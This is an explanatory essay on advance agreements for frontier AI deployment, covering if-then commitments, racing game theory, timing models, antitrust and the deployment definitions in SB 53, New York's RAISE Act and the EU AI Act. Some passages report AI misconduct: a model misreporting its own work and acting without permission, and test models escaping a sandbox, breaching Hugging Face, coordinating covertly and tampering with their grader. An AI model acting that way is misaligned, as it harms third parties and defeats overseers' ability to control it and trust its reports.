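# Agreeing in advance which AI deployments are risky and when deployment is legitimate

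## What does it mean to agree in advance on risky deployment?

In an advance agreement on AI deployment, companies, governments or both decide, before a powerful AI system exists, which uses of it would be dangerous and what must be true before anyone may go ahead with one. Deploying a system, in the broadest sense, means making it available for use, but laws and company policies differ on whether that begins with the developer's own staff, outside testers or the public. Some existing agreements are policies that a company writes for itself, some are state laws, and a few are contracts with outside inspectors.

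Most such agreements concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Unlike a narrow system that only reads X-rays, say, the same frontier model can write software, summarise a lease and answer questions about viruses, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Ordinary safety rules are therefore hard to apply, because they tend to start from a product's intended use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI-specific risk standards predate these models and were designed for narrow systems.

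Few companies can build a frontier model, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers this an advantage because regulators can follow them without a large new bureaucracy. Laws usually identify these companies by how much computation they use in training. In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a US federal law that adds a financial test. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

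### From training to release

A frontier model usually reaches the public in stages, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, the company releases it to customers and other organisations. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and some models never reach the last one. In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. As the blogger Zvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

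The middle stage gets the least attention from outsiders, although the newest models often spend a long time in it. Anthropic's staff used the company's Mythos model widely late in its development, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Employees may use such a model to write code, run experiments or produce training data for its successor, so its faults can spread before any customer has seen it.

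Harms from internal deployment can also spread beyond the company. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models running without their usual guardrails had escaped a test environment. They broke into a database that held the answers to their test and belonged to Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools. The public never had access to these models, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Fifteen months earlier, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had concluded that governance of internal deployment "appears absent".

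### The deployment problem

Suppose a developer suspects that its next model will be able to do something very dangerous. If it continues, its system may cause a catastrophe, but if it waits, a less careful developer may build such a model first. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, called this the deployment problem. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares developers to runners who each want to be first across a field where a single mine could kill them all.

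In principle, a developer should deploy a model when holding back is riskier than going ahead, but it can only estimate both risks roughly. It cannot be sure its own model is safe, since training a model not to misbehave may only teach it to hide the misbehaviour. The developer knows even less about its rivals' models. It also stands to gain a great deal of money and influence from concluding that its own model is the safe one.

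Anthropic faced a mild version of this problem in the summer of 2022, when it finished training the first Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held the model back for more internal testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei said "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it wasn't clear-cut. The case shows that waiting can let a rival get ahead. It doesn't show a rival's release causing a catastrophe, because ChatGPT caused none, and its launch also alerted regulators to the risks.

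In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered further tests, even though competitors were rushing out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says the team tested for almost a week, decided the model was weaker than it had feared, and released it slightly late. Anthropic's written policy already prescribed what to do if the tests had confirmed the team's fears: strengthen security and block dangerous answers or, if those measures weren't ready, deliberately weaken the model or postpone its release.

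A delay matters more when competitors are close. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

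People disagree about whether this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would like to slow down but none dares to do it alone. If it is, an agreement would give all of them what they already want, and the hard part would be trust. Karnofsky strongly rejects that view in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. If some developers or governments would race even with a guarantee that everyone else had stopped, an agreement needs a way to bind them as well as a way to build trust.

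Later events provide some evidence for each side. When Amodei called for an industry slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### The parts of an agreement

An advance agreement links a trigger to a duty. If a model has a specified capability, its developer must take a specified action. A company's promise in this form is called an if-then commitment. A usable agreement must also specify who is bound by it, who produces evidence, who rules on that evidence, and how the terms can be changed. The right-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is the full text of an invented clause between a developer, Northlake, and a country, Arden.

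| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Parties | Northlake and the government of Arden agree as follows. |
| Trigger | If a Northlake model, with its refusals switched off, can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a listed pathogen, |
| Duty | Northlake will give nobody outside its testing team access to that model until hired attackers have failed for 30 days to get such guidance past its safeguards. |
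| Evidence | Two outside laboratories, with full access to the model, test both the capability and the safeguards and send their results to Arden. |
| Judge | Arden's Office of Model Safety decides whether the model meets the trigger and whether Northlake has done its duty. |
| Rule for changes | Either party may propose a change once a year, with published reasons. No change applies to a model already under test. |

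Small differences in wording change what the clause covers. Without the phrase "with its refusals switched off", Northlake could argue that a model able to give every step but trained to refuse never meets the trigger. "Nobody outside its testing team" bars most of Northlake's own staff, who could all use the model if the clause said "no customer" instead. The clause doesn't settle what happens if the two laboratories disagree and the Office takes a year to decide.

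Real agreements have the same parts, though often not all of them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two triggers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains them: a "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create new routes. A model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

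What counts as "sufficiently" depends on who judges. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally requested delays to models on two occasions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). All of these judges sit within OpenAI's own structure. Anthropic's June proposal would instead make a government agency the judge, with the power to block or withdraw a model.

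Anthropic's six-week delay comes with a duty, but Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. An independent audit would help with the first complaint but wouldn't automatically fix the second. Zvi raises a similar problem in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei proposes that the law should require risk assessments, and Zvi asks who decides what must be in them and whether they are good enough.

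Test results are only one kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also draws on outside research, expert advice, experience with models already in use, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. Some developers now assemble such material into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of, which limits how far anyone judging a deployment can rely on one.

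An agreement also needs a rule for changing it, because otherwise whoever made the promise can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes companies' if-then commitments as early drafts, often vague and thinly justified, that companies should keep revising. Such commitments do go out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI declared its original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Anthropic's proposed law would require a review of its criteria at least once a year, because the computation needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall.

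### Too risky, or not theirs to decide?

People who object to a deployment may mean either of two things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Suppose a contractor connects an AI system to the pumps that supply a town's water without telling the council or the residents. The system is excellent, has been thoroughly tested, and runs for ten years without a problem. The deployment was safe, but the contractor had no right to make that choice for the town.

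Suppose an elected parliament faces a winter of power shortages. After public hearings and honest advice, it votes to let an AI system run the national grid, knowing that its experts see a one in fifty chance of a long blackout. The deployment is risky even though parliament is the proper body to decide on it.

The grid case is about riskiness, meaning how likely harm is and how bad it would be. A second vote would not make the grid safer. The water case is about legitimacy, which is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers other people, whether or not the decision is a good one. More testing would not have corrected the contractor's fault. Philosophers disagree about where legitimacy comes from.

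Both questions involve deciding how much risk is acceptable. A test can suggest that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, but it can't determine whether that is too high. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note, whereas frontier AI companies mostly apply their own thresholds. The 2025 framework for private governance describes a related choice, whether developers should release frontier models for anyone to download, as a matter of "both technocracy and politics".

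### Kinds of agreement

The same trigger and duty can appear in very different documents, which vary in whom they bind and who can complain when a party breaks its commitment.

- A company's own promise binds only the company that makes it, which can usually also amend it; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one.
- A contract binds those who sign it, and each can take the other to court. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
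- A pact between companies commits rivals to the same rule, which can bring trouble under competition law, the subject of Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027.
- A law binds every developer it covers, willing or not, as California's SB 53 does.
- A treaty binds states, which must then control the developers on their own territory. Amodei's September plan leaves international coordination, China included, until last.

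In practice these forms overlap. OpenAI says its contracts with evaluators also help carry out the commitments it made to the government under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but companies still write the terms of those policies because, as Transformer points out, the law sets no minimum standard for them.

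## Why settle the terms before the system exists?

The main reason to write these agreements before the system exists has to do with the people who must sign them. Writing them would be easier later, when developers could measure what the system does instead of guessing.

A developer that doesn't know whether it will be ahead or behind has a reason to want rules that protect whoever is behind. It loses that reason once it is clearly ahead, and the same is true of countries. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, arguing that the US was ahead of China and had to stay ahead (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026).

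It is also easier for a company to make a promise early. A company that agrees today to hold back a model due in three years gives up nothing this quarter, but once the model is finished, it has customers waiting and investors to answer to. Agreeing early also leaves time to build safeguards, and a written trigger gives the company a reason to start. A company that wrote down in 2023 what would count as too dangerous can't easily decide in 2026 that its new model falls just short. People will notice if it repeals the promise instead, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause unilaterally.

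### The if-then commitment

The usual form for such a promise is the if-then commitment. AI companies began publishing policies of this kind in late 2023. Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the idea that year, and he argued for it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had fairly detailed policies, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar by an international summit in France in 2025.

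Karnofsky's main example is a would-be attacker with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. Suppose a model could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even keep a copy.

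People can sign an agreement on risky models without agreeing on when, or whether, such models will exist. Someone who expects one next year will see the agreement as a demand for strong safeguards soon, while someone who doubts one will ever exist is agreeing to little more than some tests. A pause with a fixed start date doesn't appeal to the doubter in the same way, because they would bear its burdens even if no such model were ever built.

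A company that commits in advance also knows what to work on. If it expects the dangerous capability in a certain number of years, it can work backward from that date to plan its hiring. Anthropic said it had to greatly expand its security, misuse-prevention and testing teams to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own standard in time.

Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from chasing large commercial opportunities. He hoped companies would try them for a year or two, that auditors and industry standards would follow, and that governments would then turn the parts that worked into law. In the meantime, he allowed for an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a developer who isn't complying is close to building a more capable model. This keeps careful developers from losing to careless ones. But when the leading companies are a few months apart, one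 strong competitor outside the agreement could release everyone else from it.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows what an agreement must do to hold under this pressure. In it, Northlake, the invented developer from the sample clause, has a rival called Calder. Each can deploy now or wait until its model is safer. Northlake's number comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

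| | Calder waits | Calder deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Northlake waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Northlake deploys** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Calder waits, Northlake gets 4 by deploying and 3 by waiting. If Calder deploys, Northlake gets 1 by deploying and 0 by waiting. Deploying is better for Northlake whatever Calder does, and Calder can reason the same way. So they both deploy and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had waited.

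Now suppose the two developers sign an agreement to wait, with a penalty of 3 for breaking it, and inspectors have a 0.5 chance of detecting a breach. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Deploying gains a developer only 1, whatever the other does, so waiting is now better.

Suppose the agreement defines "deploy" vaguely. Northlake gives its model to 5,000 of its own employees and a few partner companies, and calls this testing. If inspectors can prove only half of the breaches they detect, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75. That is less than the gain of 1, so both developers go back to deploying.

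| Northlake's expected payoff | Calder waits: wait / deploy | Calder deploys: wait / deploy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Penalty, clear definition | 3 / 2.5 | 0 / −0.5 |
| Penalty, vague definition | 3 / 3.25 | 0 / 0.25 |

The last two rows have the same inspectors and penalty and differ only in wording. To make up for the vague wording, the parties would have to raise the penalty above 4 or the chance of detection above two in three.

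With the same numbers, whether a developer should prefer an agreement depends on how likely it thinks it is to lead. Suppose that without an agreement one developer will deploy alone, and that each has an even chance of being the one. Each then expects 2 on average, which is worse than the 3 it would get if both waited. Northlake should prefer the agreement unless it thinks its chance of winning is above three in four. Both developers could believe their chances are that high, even though at most one can be right.

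The payoffs assume that winning alone is only a little better than waiting together. A developer or president who thinks the winner takes everything might value deploying alone at 6. Cheating on a partner who waits would then gain 3, more than the expected penalty of 1.5, so even the clear definition would not deter it. For some players, the prize may outweigh any penalty the others could realistically impose.

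### Objections to agreeing early

No agreement can cover everything that might happen. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract, and one about machines that don't exist yet is bound to have many gaps. Even a perfect clause on biological weapons, signed by every leading company in 2024, would not have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 AI agents escaped, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them joined the attack, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

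Karnofsky replies that different dangers often call for the same precautions, such as strong security for model weights, so a company that prepares for one danger is partly ready for others. Weight security wouldn't have contained OpenAI's agents, because their escape didn't involve theft, but a general duty to contain models under test might have. The usual remedy for an incomplete contract is to name someone to decide the cases it doesn't cover.

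This kind of agreement suits some harms poorly, however well it is written. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments are meant for dangers someone can prevent at a definite point. When damage builds up through many small incidents, watching for it and reacting may be better.

Terms written early can also continue to reflect what their writers didn't know at the time. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raised this concern about a narrower case, a possible law to let AI companies cooperate on safety. The expert worried that new technology might soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas an agency can amend or withdraw its guidance more easily.

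In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei objects to the 2023 calls to pause AI by asking what anyone would have done with the extra time. He writes that using the models of that period to study the risks of later ones was like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". This is a decent argument against stopping in 2023, but a much weaker one against agreeing then on what would justify stopping later, since an if-then commitment requires little until a model comes near the trigger.

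A developer may also steer its model to just below the trigger. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest the dangerous capability is near. Testers need a buffer anyway, because they can't safely test whether a chatbot enables novices to release a plague. They use easier tasks instead, such as laboratory work on a pathogen that doesn't spread between people, or questions about biology. A model that fails these probably can't do the harder task, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A developer could still aim just below the earlier trigger, but its model would then be further from the dangerous capability.

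Half-hearted testing is harder to deal with. A model may look incapable until somebody prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it better tools. An agreement therefore has to require a serious attempt to get the model's best performance, but the company making the attempt would often prefer it to fail.

### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligent AI might be able to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

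His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

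Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about one person in forty dies in the meantime. The best time to wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe from launching today and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. A negative result means launching immediately.

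Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula then gives an optimal wait of zero if the risk today is 5%, about eight months if it is 20%, and a little over nine years if it is 50%. If research removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the optimal wait is zero even at 50%, because people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell.

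But research probably won't proceed at a steady rate. Before the system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once they have it, Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. The best strategy in many of his scenarios is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then holding the system back for some months or a few years.

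Bostrom also models a developer that doesn't know how risky its system is but can run tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch if the results look good enough and otherwise keep working, which does better than any fixed launch date. This rule is very close to an if-then commitment, so its terms need not wait until the system exists. Bostrom adds that tests are of little use unless the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

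Bostrom acknowledges that his model leaves out a great deal. It counts only people alive now, so the loss from extinction is eight billion lives, excluding the generations that would have followed. Including those generations could justify far longer delays, as his 2003 work showed. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether digital minds matter morally. Even among people alive now, no single launch date is best for everyone, because the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy.

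The model also has a single decision-maker, who can set the date and has no rivals. Bostrom warns that an international pause could itself become a prisoner's dilemma, with some countries cheating in secret. He thinks a law that allows deployment only once a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough. He doesn't offer the 97% as policy advice, and it would be a mistake to treat it that way.

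### Would competition law allow it?

Rival companies need legal advice before agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal regardless of the reason, including price fixing and agreements that do nothing but limit output. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output, in which case a safety argument is unlikely to make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

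In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei said that some coordination might need a waiver from competition law. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company wouldn't wait for one. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to improve their products more slowly. As Stan explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. It uses Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. This complicates the case for making safety agreements in the open, since plaintiffs can cite public statements about them as evidence.

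The case was still at an early stage on 27 October, when the plaintiffs were opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to leave it and go to arbitration (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). AI companies had meanwhile asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

The current enforcers are unlikely to support an antitrust exemption for AI companies that cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their reactions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was friendlier and offered to meet with any AI company that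 had a concern. Most experts on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel also opposed an exemption but would welcome official guidance. One said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), the two agencies were already revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000.

Much of the legal risk in an if-then commitment between rivals depends on what they agree to do when the condition is met. Telling each other about a newly found weakness or a malicious user resembles sharing cyber threat information, which US agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if companies did it properly. A joint promise to delay a release is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids. Each company can still make that promise on its own, and a law could impose the same delay on all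 of them. The plaintiffs stress that no agency had compelled the companies to slow down.

### China and the length of the lead

A US law would not cover China, and the US government is wary of broader arrangements. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that same week to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could help after an accident, but it sets no conditions on deploying AI.

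China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to blunt China's progress and compared the companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also wanted China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

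The suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for China's ruling party to catch up. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while the US continues to restrict exports to it, so China would have to slow down alongside a rival that is also trying to keep it behind. The Toda Peace Institute argued in June 2026 that a coalition of democracies isn't enough, and it wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in capability. Bostrom suggests a smaller step, with the US and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period and perhaps letting inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

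How much this matters depends on whether the US needs China's agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) states that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes Amodei to mean that a US slowdown alone would probably be enough, though he acknowledges that Amodei never quite says so. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to slow down too.

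Lifland's group would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. The group doubts that blocking models at capability thresholds is the best way to control the pace, and prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

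The group's forecasts suggest that the domestic measures might gain little time. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The group estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. It estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at two or three days. These are median results from the group's model, and it calls the waiting-period figures highly uncertain.

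Much of the dispute depends on how long the safety work will take, which nobody knows. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he thinks the American lead is rarely more than a year, so a slowdown that long would use up the whole lead if China continued at full speed. By his estimates, the US can take that time without losing its lead only if export controls lengthen the lead or China agrees to slow down too.

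## When does an AI system count as deployed?

In the game between Northlake and Calder, a vague definition of "deploy" was enough to make cheating worthwhile. Real laws also have to define "deploy" or an equivalent term. Their definitions mostly agree about models on sale to the public. The hard cases come earlier, when only a company's own staff are using the model or when it is still being tested.

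### The wording of three laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The full text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), makes an exception when the third party gets the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company's employees are presumably not third parties, so the company could give all of them a model without deploying it. It is less clear whether the exception covers a bank that tries out a model on real loan files for six months before buying it, because the bank is both evaluating the model and using it.

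Some duties under SB 53 begin before deployment. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" one if it also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect models they haven't released.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* treats the two definitions of "deploy" as identical. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before doing any of those things, but the statement covers the company's owners and contacts, not its models.

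The EU's AI Act has two terms where the American laws have one. "Placing on the market" means first making an AI system or a general-purpose model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, to someone else or for the company's "own use". Here, a model is the trained network, and a system is a model plus the interface, tools and other software that let it do things. The second definition covers only systems, so a general-purpose model comes under the Act when its developer places it on the market.

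The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before either event, as well as systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission could still start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

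### One model at five moments

Suppose Northlake, a large developer with offices in New York and Dublin, trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations. Training ends in January. In February its staff start using Heron to write code, and in April two outside firms test it. Northlake starts selling access in June. In October it publishes the weights, so anyone can download a copy and change it.

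The table shows what each law adds at each moment. The EU column assumes that Northlake has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the AI Act.

| Moment | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: training ends | Northlake's published framework already applies to Heron, including the security of its weights. Northlake must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. | The same, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Northlake must have filed its disclosure statement before training. | Disputed. The Commission dates risk duties from the start of training, but the Act exempts research and testing. |
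| February: staff use | Northlake must follow its framework's process for reviewing risks before using Heron "extensively". It sends the state confidential summaries of internal risks. | The same. | Disputed. Duties may begin once the Dublin staff use Heron. |
| April: outside testers | Nothing new. | Nothing new. | Nothing new from the testing itself. |
| June: paid access | Northlake publishes a transparency report with Heron's intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. | The same. | Heron is on the market. Northlake owes technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data and a detailed report on risks. |
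| October: weights | Probably no new report if Heron hasn't changed. | The same. | No second market placement. Northlake updates its risk report if publishing the weights materially undermines it. |

Publishing Heron's weights in October is the one step Northlake can't take back, yet it may add the fewest duties. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "new" or "substantially modified" model, and Heron has been on sale since June, so publishing its weights may not require one. Under the AI Act, a model reaches the market only once. Northlake must still follow its own framework when it decides to publish the weights, so its duties at that point depend largely on what it wrote there.

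The April row is easier to defend because, if giving a model to outside testers counted as deployment, Northlake would have to publish its transparency report before it had the test results the report should include.

### California's confidential reports

SB 53 has a separate reporting requirement for internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the Office in writing. The law specifically includes the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms its developer uses to oversee it.

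Only officials who need the information may see these summaries, and Californians can't get them through a public-records request. The secrecy has decent reasons behind it, since a summary might expose a weakness in an unreleased model's safeguards or reveal Northlake's product plans to a rival. But someone who wanted to know what Heron was doing inside Northlake between February and June could read only the company's general framework.

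*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the Office gets summaries instead of test results or logs, and that SB 53 gives it no independent way to check those summaries. The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that does few assessments will have little to send.

SB 53 gives developers some reasons to be honest. It bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger. According to Gluck, New York's law has no such protection for employees. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but that is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

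### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

It is unsettled whether the AI Act applies in February, when only Northlake's staff have access to Heron. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) argues that the Act usually does apply to internal deployment. Its clearest evidence is the phrase "own use" in the definition of putting into service. If Northlake builds a coding assistant around Heron and gives it to the Dublin office, Northlake has supplied a system for its own use in the EU.

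Moving the computers out of the EU wouldn't necessarily exempt Northlake. The Act also covers companies abroad if people in the EU use what their systems produce, so Northlake could still be covered if it ran Heron in New York and sent the results to Dublin. A developer that kept both its staff and its results outside the EU would have a much better claim to be exempt.

These arguments concern systems, while the Act's duties on large-scale risk apply to general-purpose models. Pistillo connects the two through Recital 97, a paragraph in the Act's preamble. Under it, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service also counts as having placed the model on the market. Employees hardly ever use a model without at least an interface, and a model that does research also needs access to code and computing power. Most models in serious internal use would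 therefore be covered.

He adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then apply when a company used a narrow, weaker system internally but not when it used its most capable general-purpose model.

A bolder argument is that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines support this, since their examples of market placement include a model that a company uses for internal processes. Pistillo has doubts, because this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves almost no difference between the Act's two terms.

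Recital 97 also supports the other side, because it excludes a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Northlake could say this describes its coding assistant. The Commission could answer that a model that helps build next year's product is essential to that product, and this argument would be stronger the more of the work Heron did.

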